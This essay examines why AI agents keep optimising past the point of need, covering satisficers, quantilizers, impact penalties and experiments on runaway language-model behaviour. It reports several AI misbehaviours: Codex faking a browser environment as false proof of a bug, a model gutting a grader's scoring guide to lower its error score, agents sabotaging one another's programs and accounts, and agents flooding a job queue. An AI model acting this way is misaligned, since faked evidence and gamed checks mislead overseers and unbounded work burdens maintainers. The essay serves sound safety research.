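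Arbital replaces the instruction to maximise the probability of success with a threshold, so that the broomstick doesn't keep working just to become more certain. Any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron is good enough. In the bug example, the agent would be 94 percent sure after four passes and 97 percent sure after five, so it could stop after the fifth even if further passes carried no penalty.

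The threshold allows the agent to stop but doesn't require it to. A plan that floods the workshop also has at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron, so it meets the threshold too. Arbital adds that each part of the agent needs its own limits. If one process inside a well-behaved agent tries to save memory "as far as possible", the system still contains a goal without an end. A bug-finding agent limited to five bugs would have the same fault if it told a sub-agent to search for duplicates as thoroughly as it could.

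### Armstrong's objection to satisficing

A satisficer is an agent that accepts any option above a threshold, while a maximiser takes the option with the highest expected score. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to change its own program may be about as dangerous as a maximiser. A maximiser's expected score is at least as high as a satisficer's, so becoming one is an easy way for a satisficer to reach its target, and nothing in its rules forbids the change.

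A reader of the post supplied a case in which the change is necessary. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss she receives 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, because that meets her target, so before the toss she expects

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

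A maximiser would hold out for the 10 and could expect 9. Sally can meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the coin lands.

The example works because Sally judges each decision separately. Another reader pointed out that she could instead choose a whole strategy in advance, including refusing the 9, and then wouldn't need to change herself. Armstrong agreed but was not much reassured, because such a satisficer already acts like a maximiser. His title claims more than his argument shows. A satisficer that has reached its target gains nothing by becoming a maximiser, but its rule gives it no reason to avoid the change, because the rule doesn't specify how to choose among acceptable options.

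The discussion also shows that "good enough" can mean reaching an expected total or reaching a capped score. If the target is an expected total of nine bugs, a plan with a 1 percent chance of finding 1,000 bugs and otherwise finding none meets it, because the expected number is 10. The operator could instead cap the score at nine, so that a tenth bug adds nothing. The gamble is then worth only 0.09, and the agent will reject it. But an agent that maximises a capped score has the same problem as the broomstick, and will keep checking that it really has found nine bugs.

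Most operators are unlikely to face a bug-finding agent that rewrites itself any time soon, but agents already start other agents. An agent with a target of ten confirmed bugs could meet it by starting fifty sub-agents and telling each to find as many as possible. Another reader of Armstrong's post considered this the more realistic danger, because the sub-agents may continue unsupervised after the satisficer has met its target.

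### Mild optimisation

Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes mildness, the property that satisficing fails to guarantee. If somebody asks a mild optimiser to paint one car pink, it paints one car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its chance of success. Mildness concerns how hard an agent tries, whatever its goal. In the bug example, an agent that rounded probabilities to three decimal places would be crudely mild. After 11 passes, the chance that an error remained would round to zero, so the agent would gain nothing from another pass.

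It is difficult to keep an agent mild when it can delegate or modify itself. Arbital calls satisficing reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer can approve of its own way of deciding, but it can also approve of replacing it with maximisation. A mild optimiser would have to count the effort of everything it starts, including other agents. Otherwise it could do very little itself and leave the hard searching to a system it had built. Arbital presents this as an open problem and offers no working method.

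Counting a sub-agent's steps against its parent's budget helps make agents mild by limiting how much work they do. But mildness also requires that they not use that budget to seek an extreme result.

### Penalties for side effects

Another remedy keeps the goal but subtracts points for changes to the rest of the world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna, who also worked on the collection of gaming examples, said that many imagined AI catastrophes can be seen as side effects of an ordinary goal. It is hard to write down everything people value, but a general rule such as "have a low impact" might cover many of the things they don't want. With such a rule, the operator of a bug-finding agent wouldn't have to list maintainers' lost evenings, duplicate reports and delayed releases one by one.

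The designer still needs a measure of impact. After concluding that satisficing was unlikely to work, Armstrong proposed comparing the world with one in which the AI had never existed, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*. If the AI's impact is low, the two worlds should not differ much.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) develops a more exact measure, based on which situations remain within reach. If the quickest route to a situation takes N steps, its reachability is

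γᴺ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. (When the number of steps is uncertain, the formula uses an average.) The agent loses points when its action makes situations harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

For example, suppose the situation is an empty queue of reports, each step is a week, and γ is 0.99. While the queue is empty, its reachability is 1. The earlier example's backlog of 104 reports would take two years, or 104 steps, to clear, so reachability would fall to 0.99 to the power of 104, or about 0.35. An agent that caused the backlog would lose 0.65 for this one situation. If γ were exactly 1, the measure would record only whether the queue could ever be empty again, and the agent would lose nothing because the maintainers would eventually clear it. Most of the harm from a flood of reports is delay, so a measure that detects only permanent damage would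 miss most of the harm.

A general penalty also has trouble with side effects that people want. So many devices run curl that even a good fix to it has widespread effects. If the penalty counts those effects, the agent will avoid useful repairs. If the designer exempts them, somebody has to specify which effects are welcome, which is some of the work the penalty was meant to save.

Arbital's *Low impact* suggests that such an agent would try to fill the cauldron with the smallest possible impact. But an agent that tries as hard as it can to minimise its impact is still optimising without limit, and may find strange ways to bring the measured impact to zero. Arbital proposes combining the remedies in a single agent that has a small, achievable goal, is penalised for impact, and optimises only mildly for both the goal and low impact.

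### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the most precise of these proposals. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised it in *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a base distribution, which is the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent person, would take each possible action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen share, q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth of what the trusted source might do. With q = 1 it imitates the source, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the source might take.

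The appeal of this design is that it limits harm that the goal doesn't mention. The quantilizer discards some actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest, and the scaling factor is never more than 1/q. So if the base behaviour takes action a with probability D(a), and the quantilizer takes it with probability Q(a), then

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up over all actions gives

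expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base behaviour

This holds for any cost that is never negative, even if nobody has measured it. At q = 0.1, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base behaviour.

Suppose a researcher chooses among 100 equally likely plans for a week's work. Ninety-nine of them take none of the maintainers' time. In the other, the researcher files 120 reports, which take 3 hours each to check, or 360 hours in total. On average, the researcher takes up 3.6 hours of the maintainers' time. An agent that maximises the number of reports always chooses the plan with 120 reports and takes up 360 hours. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the top ten plans, so it chooses that plan one time in ten and takes up 36 hours on average. This is exactly ten times the researcher's average, the most the bound allows. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares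 the idea to choosing an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is likely to be safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten.

The bound applies to an average, so the flood can still happen in any given week. Ten times the base level of harm is also tolerable only if the base level is low. Human researchers working by hand seldom file 120 reports in a week, so their habits would make a fairly safe base. The habits of people who used AI tools in 2026 would make a much worse one, because large batches were not unusual for them.

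The choice of base also affects Taylor's answer to Armstrong. A quantilizer is unlikely to hand its work to a maximiser if the trusted source used as its base would hardly ever do so. Once starting a swarm of agents becomes a normal way to work, the base no longer makes it unlikely that the quantilizer will start one.

#### Repeated use

MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The reason is that the factor of 1/q can apply again with every choice.

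Suppose a researcher has a 1 in 10 chance of sending a large batch of reports in any given week, independently of the other weeks, and the large batches score highest. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes a fresh choice each week will send a large batch every week. The maintainers may be able to absorb one large batch, but not three in a row. The quantilizer is certain to send three in three weeks, while the researcher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The quantilizer is therefore 10 times as likely as the researcher to send a large batch in one week, but 10³ times as likely to send three in a row. For harm that depends on n choices together, the bound on this factor is (1/q)ⁿ. After ten choices at q = 0.1, the bound is ten billion, which is too high to give useful protection.

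If the weekly costs added up, the total would stay within ten times the base. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, assuming independent costs. But a queue violates that kind of assumption, because a batch costs more when earlier ones are still waiting. The agent could keep the overall factor at 10 by making one random choice among complete three-week plans. It would then have to follow the plan without choosing again each week, so it would be less able to respond to what it finds. Alternatively, it could use a larger q each week. To keep the factor at 10, q must be about 0.46 over three weeks and about 0.79 over ten. At 0.79, the agent rejects only the worst fifth of what the researcher might do.

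#### Tests and practical use

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a score that differed from what the designer wanted. In the pinball game, an agent could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Maximising agents exploited the flawed scores in all three games, and the quantilizers did better than the maximisers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one game, with q at 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game for which the theory gave a guarantee.

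Carey also notes that the guarantee applies if the factors the score leaves out can make an action much worse than it looks, but better only to a limited extent. It fails if those factors have no limit in either direction, and then only imitation has a guaranteed minimum. *When to use quantilization* adds that the designer must convey everything important through the score or the demonstrations. For a bug-finding agent, that would include the restraint of a good reporter, who asks how a project wants to receive several findings before sending them.

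A rough quantilizer is easy to build with a language model. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests taking N samples from the base behaviour and choosing the best. An action can be chosen only if it is sampled, so its probability rises by a factor of at most N, and ten samples give the same bound as q = 0.1. Training a model to be a quantilizer is harder. A writer at the research organisation Forethought calls it an open problem in a reply to readers of the organisation's newsletter.

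In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind argues that making an agent optimise less strongly restricts all of its planning, including the useful parts, and doesn't expect the benefits to justify this. It is more favourable to training that ignores outcomes beyond a short horizon, so that the agent has no incentive to learn elaborate long-term strategies. In bug-finding, though, the burden on maintainers usually appears after the report is submitted, so short-horizon training would help only if the people or systems that approve each step took that later burden into account.

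### Endless plans without an endless goal

All these remedies change how an agent chooses. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a 2022 essay, argues that this may be the wrong thing to change, because a system that isn't an agent can also produce a plan without limits. Its example is a language model that only answers questions and has no memory or long-term goals. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model answers with a short program.

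The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The model can suggest such a program without wanting power or paperclips, because it has learned to give good answers, and a program that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. "Optimality" in the title refers to this search for what works. In the essay, the search is the source of the danger, and agents are only one of its results.

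If the model lists ten ideas, the program calls it eleven times and ends. But each call includes a note that programs can query the model again. If more than one in ten of the generated programs starts another list of ten, the spawn rate exceeds 1 and the expected number of tasks has no limit. This can happen even though each of the model's answers is bounded, as is any goal it pursues. BabyAGI, which appeared the following year, was a simpler real example of a loop around a model that only answered prompts.

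The essay continues the story until the programs organise themselves into a system that kills people, but offers no evidence for this beyond its plausibility. It acknowledges that the code might just crash or place a dozen orders for paperclips. The early steps of the story are still enough to support the point about endless tasks. They suggest that operators should examine what a plan will do when it runs, even if they have good reason to believe that the model that produced it has modest goals.

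### Are language models optimisers at all?

The main objection to this view is that language models, unlike the broomstick, don't maximise an explicit score when they answer a request. They learn to imitate human text, and further training then makes some kinds of answer more likely. *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, a discussion from February 2026, opens with the argument that current models satisfice and don't seem to reason about removing the last bit of doubt. Companies train them to be helpful, and they still stop, even though helpfulness has no natural end either.

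This is a strong objection to the over-verification argument as a description of present systems. The argument follows from the mathematics of maximising an expected score, so it needn't apply to a system that doesn't maximise one. A model's training data also includes many examples of people finishing a job, so the model may supply the stopping point that the instruction leaves out, much as the contractor would.

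One reply is that a model can act as though it had an explicit score without containing one. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes a model as seeking something if this helps to predict its outputs, and makes no claim about its internal mechanisms. If training rewards an agent for every extra bug, it may favour habits that lead to more bugs. The February discussion accepts this possibility, and its list of plausible causes includes training on open-ended tasks and rewards that accumulate without a final reward or a time penalty. An operator who wants to avoid runaway optimisation should therefore check how the developer trained the model as well as what the prompt says.

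Others expect the behaviour to change as models improve. In the same discussion, one participant argued that models stop mainly because they lose track of long tasks, so more capable models with the same values might not stop. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that hard problems seem to require dogged pursuit, and that a system probably couldn't match humanity's large achievements without it. According to *Embedded Agency*, some ways in which a proxy diverges from its purpose appear only under strong optimisation, so their absence in weaker systems is limited evidence about stronger ones. These arguments concern future systems and can't show that a maximising model caused the floods of 2026.

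Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, accept the objection's premise that training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are all finite. They don't find this reassuring, because the model's actual behaviour then differs from what its developers intended in ways nobody has fully described. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value when people or systems optimise hard for it. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation is too much, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on it. But they are mainly concerned with the loss of human control over very capable systems, and their argument doesn't specify where to set a limit on bug reports.

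For the overload of maintainers, the more immediate reply is that the model doesn't have to be the optimiser. An operator can put a model that stops willingly into a program that calls it again, or can start a new run whenever the last one ends. A company that measures its security team by the number of bugs found then has the same open-ended goal as the broomstick, and the model is only its tool. If the model stops by itself, its own run ends, but the search continues until somebody changes the measure or stops paying for the runs.

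## Do current models stop when the work is done?

If, as some argue, missing limits in the surrounding software are the whole problem, a model in a program whose limits all work should finish the job and stop, and replacing the model should make little difference. If, as others argue, the goal or the model is at fault, the model should do unnecessary work even in a program that is certain to end, and the amount should change when someone rewords the goal or switches models without changing the code.

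There is little direct evidence on this. There are small simulations with old models, some experiments by Anthropic on its own newer models, and a few programmers' accounts of their own experiences.

### The BioBlue simulations

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models behave like the runaway optimisers of alignment theory. They used simulations simple enough that it was easy to see when the model had taken too much. At each step, the model received a few numbers describing the current state and replied with how many units of a resource, such as potatoes, to harvest or eat. The program then reported the new state and a reward. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini in 10 runs of 100 steps.

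| Simulation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable crop | Harvest steadily without exhausting it | Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, GPT-4o mini too little |
| One target level | Keep the level near its target despite random changes | Both models mostly succeeded |
| Two target levels | Keep both levels near their targets | Both models often drove one far above its target |
| Two stocks | Divide up to 10 units a step between them | Both models often put everything into one |

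In the simulations with target levels, the reward falls as a level moves above or below its target, except within a narrow band around the target. With the two stocks, each additional unit of a stock earns less than the last, so dividing units evenly between them earns the most.

This test is useful because a lack of limits can't explain the results. The program runs for a fixed number of steps, and agents can't start other agents. A model can stop consuming at any step by replying with 0.

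In one run with two levels, GPT-4o mini kept both close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps. It then kept consuming for the second level although that level was already too high, and finished 227 above the target. In another run, the model raised its consumption for the second level by 5 units at nearly every step from step 31, going from 15 to 325, and the level ended 10,978 above its target. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from this run, the first level stayed within 10 of its target, so the model could still regulate one level while it kept increasing its consumption for the other.

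The runs with two stocks failed in a similar way. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided its 10 units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it gave all 10 to the first stock, until the totals were 1,076 and 154. Assuming the reward for another unit is inversely proportional to the stock's total so far, a unit of the neglected stock was by then worth seven times as much as a unit of the other. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also told the models in the prompt that balance was beneficial. This helped, but in one such run GPT-4o mini was putting everything into one stock by the sixth step.

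The competent period could last from a few steps to nearly half the run, so a test that stopped early would have missed many of the failures. This early competence also suggests that the models understood the task well enough to do it. Neither model had come close to filling its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so they hadn't run out of room for the instructions.

#### How often it happened, and how old the models are

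Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates. In a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, they and Datta Gupta explain that the failures begin at different steps and can affect either objective, so averaging the runs would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but they could still have counted the runs that failed. They write that some runs went well to the end, and that a model that had started to run away usually did not recover. The logs are public, so anyone can count the failures, but with 10 runs the estimate would be rough, because 5 failures out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 80 percent.

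The models are also old. The team did most of the research at a hackathon in January and February 2025, using two small, cheap models from 2024. The paper's February 2026 revision still reports on only those two, and no other team is known to have replicated the work on newer models. BioBlue is good evidence that a language model can run away inside a program with a sound limit, but it doesn't show how likely a 2026 model is to do the same.

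### Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents using newer Claude models managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other means of coordinating, and they soon set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

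Each agent had some reason to send more requests. Suppose ten agents send requests at the same rate and the system picks among the requests at random, so each agent gets 10 percent of the places. An agent that doubles its rate gets about 18 percent. If all ten double their rates, each gets 10 percent again, and the system has twice as many requests to handle. An agent that then slows down alone gets a smaller share.

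This case is weaker evidence that models don't stop than the numbers make it seem. Most of the jobs were still waiting, so the agents had not continued past the end of their work. They either did not detect that trying harder was achieving nothing, or detected it and continued. The repetition also came from background programs, which a model needs to write only once. A cap on the agent's own steps would not have caught this, while a rate limit on the queue would have prevented the flood regardless of the model. The engineering view therefore explains this case fairly well.

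Anthropic attributes the flood to its agents' similarity. Agents with the same model and similar instructions tend to make the same choice at the same time, whereas people facing a crowded queue would try different things. In an early version of another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". (Such similarity may also contribute to the duplicate reports Torvalds complained about.) Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the prompts and on how readily the model collaborates.

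#### Building a game for 12 hours

The agents with the identical branch names were building a text-based fantasy game for web browsers. In the full experiment, Anthropic ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each group shared a forum and a code repository.

With 80 agents, the older Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few of them. The agents opened only about one pull request each per hour, but their changes often conflicted, and they then abandoned them. Conflicts can multiply quickly in a larger group, because 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160. The share of changes that agents merged fell as the groups grew, most steeply with the two older models.

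Newer models closed most of the pull requests they opened. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this mainly by working separately, with a typical agent writing nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of work on shared files.

The games were bad with every model. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, and their interfaces were very hard to understand. Changing the instructions made little difference, even when one agent acted as chief executive and assigned work to the rest. Newer models were better at finishing individual changes, but this didn't make the games good. The experiment doesn't show whether the models would have declared the game finished, because Anthropic let every group run for the full 12 hours.

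The merge rate is also hard to apply to a public project, because these agents merged changes into their own repository without needing an outside maintainer's approval. An agent that completes more of its pull requests may leave fewer abandoned ones, or it may just submit more work for review.

#### Giving up on an impossible job

A third experiment comes closer to testing whether a model will stop. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. Every goal was finite, but an agent that finished would soon find that another had replaced its work. The agents began to sabotage each other by disabling accounts and writing scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs.

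Across 120 runs per model, most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent forced the others out or did not settle within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. This is probably the best evidence that some newer models can stop without having reached their goal. But the improvement is uneven, as Mythos-class models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

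### Gas Town and "just two more things"

Steve Yegge's experience with Gas Town, his multi-agent coding system, seems to contradict the idea that newer models are better at finishing. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, quoted by Willison (2026), Yegge reports that the system worked brilliantly with Claude Opus up to version 4.6. What he calls the "just two more things" tic began with 4.7. Opus was never ready for real work because there was always something else to adjust in Gas Town itself. The habit persisted, and he gave up on the system.

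If each finished task literally led to two more, the spawn rate was 2. Yegge's account also fits the prediction that changing the model can change whether the work ends. But he is one user, and the passage contains no counts. He had used Gas Town only to build Gas Town itself, so its code was changing as well as the model. He also mentions other problems, and calls version 4.7 the final straw.

The goal probably contributed, because a program that improves itself has no natural point at which it is ready unless somebody writes a test for that. With Opus 4.6, Yegge may have been deciding when to stop, or the model may have been more likely to stop at a vaguely defined point.

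His account is compatible with Anthropic's game experiment, where Opus 4.6 was among the worst at closing pull requests and Opus 4.8 among the best. A model can complete each change neatly and still propose two more. If each completed task leads to more than one new task on average, completing tasks faster makes the list grow faster.

### Can a model report that it found nothing?

An agent searching for bugs can stop for the right reason only if it can report that it found nothing. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 which change, within a range of dates, had introduced a bug. Codex named a change outside the range, then one or two others that were clearly wrong, then a plausible one. When Luu demanded proof, it produced a video of the program working before the change and failing after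 it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and discovered that Codex, which had never reported that it couldn't find the cause, had built an artificial browser environment to fake the failure.

That is a single anecdote about an older model. But a model with a low error rate may still rarely return an empty report on a large project. Suppose it wrongly flags a correct file 5 percent of the time. In a project of 100 correct files, it will raise five false alarms on average and has about a 0.6 percent chance of raising none, so an operator who ends the search only when the report is empty will wait a long time.

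Luu reports that having independent agents repeatedly test an alleged bug substantially reduces the number of false findings. If each check wrongly accepts one false finding in five, three independent checks will all accept the same false finding less than 1 percent of the time. Repeated checks also discard some real bugs. If each check accepts 95 percent of real bugs, about 86 percent pass all three.

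Checks by copies of one model are unlikely to be fully independent, given how similarly Anthropic's agents behaved. In Luu's experience, giving the checkers different personas, including contrarian ones, worked better for the money than asking the same question several times.

Luu also passes on a complaint from Dennis Snell, a developer who spent a day reading reports from Anthropic's Mythos model that Anthropic had forwarded to his employer. Snell found some real vulnerabilities among a lot of slop. At about the same time, Luu was using a model that was probably somewhat weaker and getting an endless stream of bugs, with no known false ones. Both accounts are informal, and Luu's false reports may have gone unnoticed if nobody looked hard for them. Still, the accounts suggest, as Luu concludes, that the software around a model matters at least as much as the model in preventing false reports.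 Luu's software didn't end the search, though, and the model kept finding real bugs.

Models can also grade work too generously. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems in which one model grades another's output. When rating code from 1 to 5, the grader gave too much credit for tidy names, clean structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. The reference scores are imperfect because engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases and a model calibrated on their ratings scored the others.

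A model may be too suspicious under one instruction and too lenient under another. The wording could well be the cause, since "find the bugs" implies that there are some, while "rate this code" doesn't. But Luu and Wahi used different models for different tasks. A fair test would give one model the same correct code with each instruction and count how often it objects.

### Does repeated review settle?

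Many operators have one agent review the code and another repair it, and repeat this until the reviewer has no more complaints. Whether the process settles depends on what the repairs do. Suppose the code contains B real bugs. In each round the reviewer finds a share d of them, and each repair introduces r new bugs on average. The reviewer also raises a false alarms per round, and each needless repair introduces s bugs. The number of bugs after the round is then

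B × (1 − d × (1 − r)) + a × s

If r is below 1, the number falls towards

a × s / (d × (1 − r))

and stays around there. With d = 0.5, r = 0.2, a = 2 and s = 0.2, the level is 1. Code that starts with 20 bugs has about 1.1 left after ten rounds, so the early rounds are well worth having. After that, each round produces 2 false alarms and half a real finding on average, and the repairs introduce bugs as fast as they remove them. The process has settled in the sense that the code no longer improves, but the reviewer will usually have something to report. Without false alarms, the number of bugs would fall towards zero and the reports would dry up.

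Wahi's systems, which repeatedly rewrite a prompt to raise its score on a set of test cases, had to handle this sort of circling. When a change fixed some cases and broke others, the program requested a new version that fixed the original failures without causing the new ones. The model that approved changes had to be given both sets of failures, or it would have rejected correct repairs. Wahi limited each kind of retry to three attempts, after which the program restored the last version that worked.

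The rule for keeping a change also affects whether a loop can end. Wahi's program keeps a new prompt if it scores at least as well as the previous one on the test cases. That rule alone would allow an endless series of changes that leave the score unchanged. If the program instead required a higher score, a set of 100 cases would allow at most 100 accepted changes, because each would have to add at least one pass. The agent could still propose changes forever, so the program would also need a cap on rejected changes.

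A loop can also accept a bad result. Wahi's program kept earlier objections in the conversation during retries, which helped the model revise its work but also made it easier to satisfy the grader without solving the problem. In an early prototype, one model rewrote the instructions of a second model that rated code, to bring the ratings closer to the reference scores. The first model replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. This made the ratings unreadable, so the program substituted a 3 for each one. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human average than the grader's original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program accepted the change as an improvement.

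Luu has had agents meet repeatedly to improve a testing process and found that it helped, but has not managed to build a quality-improvement loop that works without outside feedback, such as occasional human input, logs or support tickets. Support tickets reflect problems users actually have, whereas a reviewing agent can keep thinking of problems that nobody will run into.

### Four explanations for the extra work

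#### Training that rewards effort

A model may add tasks because training gave higher rewards to answers that did more. Yegge's account is the best support here because he dates the change to a new version of Opus, but he doesn't establish what changed in training, and the new version may differ in many other ways. The explanation also fits the BioBlue results poorly, because replying with 325 potatoes takes no more effort than replying with 0. Someone with access to the same model before and after reinforcement training could test the explanation by running both versions in the same fixed program and counting the tasks each adds after the result has passed an independent check.

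#### Imitation of its own earlier output

A language model predicts how a text will continue, and in a long run much of that text is its own earlier replies. The accelerating BioBlue run looks very much like a model continuing its own pattern. After 15, 20, 25 and 30, the obvious next number is 35, regardless of what the potatoes are for. Imitation also explains a failure that doesn't involve maximising. Late in one run with the renewable crop, GPT-4o mini kept repeating the harvests 2, 3 and 4, although it could have taken 4 every time, since the crop grew back to 20 units even after a harvest of 4.

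A later abstract of *BioBlue* favours this explanation but leaves open why the models run away only when there are two objectives. Runs with one target level are just as repetitive, but the models mostly handled them well. The explanation is easy to test in the simulations, because the models didn't strictly need to see their earlier replies. If the failures disappear when the program shows them only the current state, imitation is probably the cause.

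It is less clear how much of agents' behavior this explains in practical work. An agent whose log is full of "one more thing" may well add another task, but Opus 4.6 worked on the same kind of project and, according to Yegge, did not get stuck.

#### Unclear completion criteria

Gas Town and the fantasy game had no definite end, and a search for bugs has none either. Without a clear end point, a model may stop too early or too late. This explanation would fit both the engineering view and the alignment view, since an operator could put a stopping criterion into a gate or into the goal.

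BioBlue is the main evidence against the view that unclear instructions cause this behavior. Its models received a lower reward whenever they ate too much, and they had responded correctly before they began consuming without limit. The hint about balance improved the results, so clearer instructions do help somewhat. The three agents rewriting one program also had clear goals, but those goals could not all be met at once.

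#### True pursuit of a maximum

A model that maximised a score would behave like the broomstick that keeps pouring. The runaway models in BioBlue were not maximising the reward they received, so they support this less than they seem to. Overeating reduced their reward at every step, and a competent maximiser would have replied with 0. At most, they were maximising consumption instead of reward.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may leave models with a tendency to treat more as better, which takes over when they become uncertain. They also suspect that developers train models on simple sums of several rewards. Under such a sum, 10 units of one thing and none of the other score the same as 5 of each, so a model loses nothing by neglecting one of them. If the value of each were instead the square root of its amount, 10 and 0 would score 3.2 while 5 and 5 would score 4.5, so the model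 would do better by balancing them. This would explain the neglected stock, but it is a guess about how companies train their models. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that their results describe behaviour and don't establish its mechanism.

The job queue is the better example of maximising, because sending requests more often could raise an agent's share of the places. But the agents may only have been persistent in trying to get their jobs accepted. An experimenter could test this by having the queue accept every job an agent had and checking whether the requests stopped.

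## Will the backlog of findings shrink?

An agent that never stops searching would do little harm if it ran out of bugs to find, or if people closed its reports as fast as they arrived. The overload of 2026 would then be temporary. Both hopes concern one quantity:

change in backlog = new reports − items closed

Project Glasswing's backlog was still growing in November, when three times as many reports lacked a known patch as in May. But a growing backlog can later shrink if most of the reports are of old bugs that gradually run out.

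New code and faulty fixes partly refill that stock, much as faulty repairs did in the earlier calculation for repeated review. Here searchers report a share d of the S hidden bugs that current tools can find each month, each fix introduces r new ones on average, and new code adds n. If the maintainers fix everything that arrives, the stock a month later is

S − d × S × (1 − r) + n

It stops changing when S equals n / (d × (1 − r)), and the number of reports a month is then

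n / (1 − r)

In the long run, the rate of reports does not depend on the share d. Better searching finds the old mistakes sooner, but after that reports arrive only as fast as the project makes new mistakes.

For example, take 500 hidden bugs, of which searchers report 20 percent a month, with 10 new bugs a month and one faulty fix in ten. The project gets 100 reports in the first month, 38 in the seventh and 19 in the thirteenth, and eventually about 11 a month. If the team can close 40 a month, its backlog peaks at about 170 after six months and disappears after about sixteen. (This counts a fix's new faults from the month of the report, which makes little difference here.)

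The backlog may not shrink as hoped. False and trivial reports keep coming after the real bugs run out, and a better tool can uncover another 500 old bugs just as the team is catching up.

### Mozilla's claim that defects are finite

In *The zero-days are numbered*, from April 2026, Mozilla announced that its Firefox 150 browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all.

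The argument starts from attackers' old advantage over defenders. An attacker needs only one bug and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while the defender has to find all of them. Fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with huge numbers of generated inputs, reaches some parts of a browser much better than others, so skilled people could always find bugs that machines missed. Mozilla reports no category or complexity of bug that people can find and the model can't, and it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If people and machines can find the same bugs, a defender who pays for enough machine time can remove the ones that attackers would have used.

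Mozilla also responds to the worry that future models will discover whole new kinds of bug. It says people designed Firefox in modules so that they could reason about whether it works correctly, which limits how strange its bugs can be. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that this may change if AI writes more of the code. Programs may then become too complicated for people to understand, and the difficulty of finding their bugs may grow at least as fast as the tools improve.

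The claim that defects are finite is almost certainly true, but their number can still be very large. For example, curl's queue includes improbable combinations of options, and its 278 command-line options can form 38,503 pairs and about 3.5 million groups of three.

The claim is also about defects, but many of the findings maintainers receive aren't defects. Mozilla limits these by making the agent prove each finding. In its core instruction, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Mozilla tells the model that a particular part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. That bug may not exist, but the test case screens out most invented ones, as GitHub's proof-of-concept rule is meant to do. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* reports that Mozilla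 had seen fewer than 15 false positives, mostly cases where the model had changed a setting to trigger a fault. With so few false positives, the findings should stop when there are no more bugs to find.

### Firefox after April

Mozilla's later releases allow a rough test of the prediction. The number of security bugs it fixed rose suddenly in 2026:

| Period or release | Security bugs fixed | Time covered |
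|---|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 | one month |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 each | one month |
| April 2026 | 423 | one month |
| Firefox 153, 21 July | 60, plus three groups of unstated size | about a month |
| Firefox 159, 27 October | 167 | two weeks |

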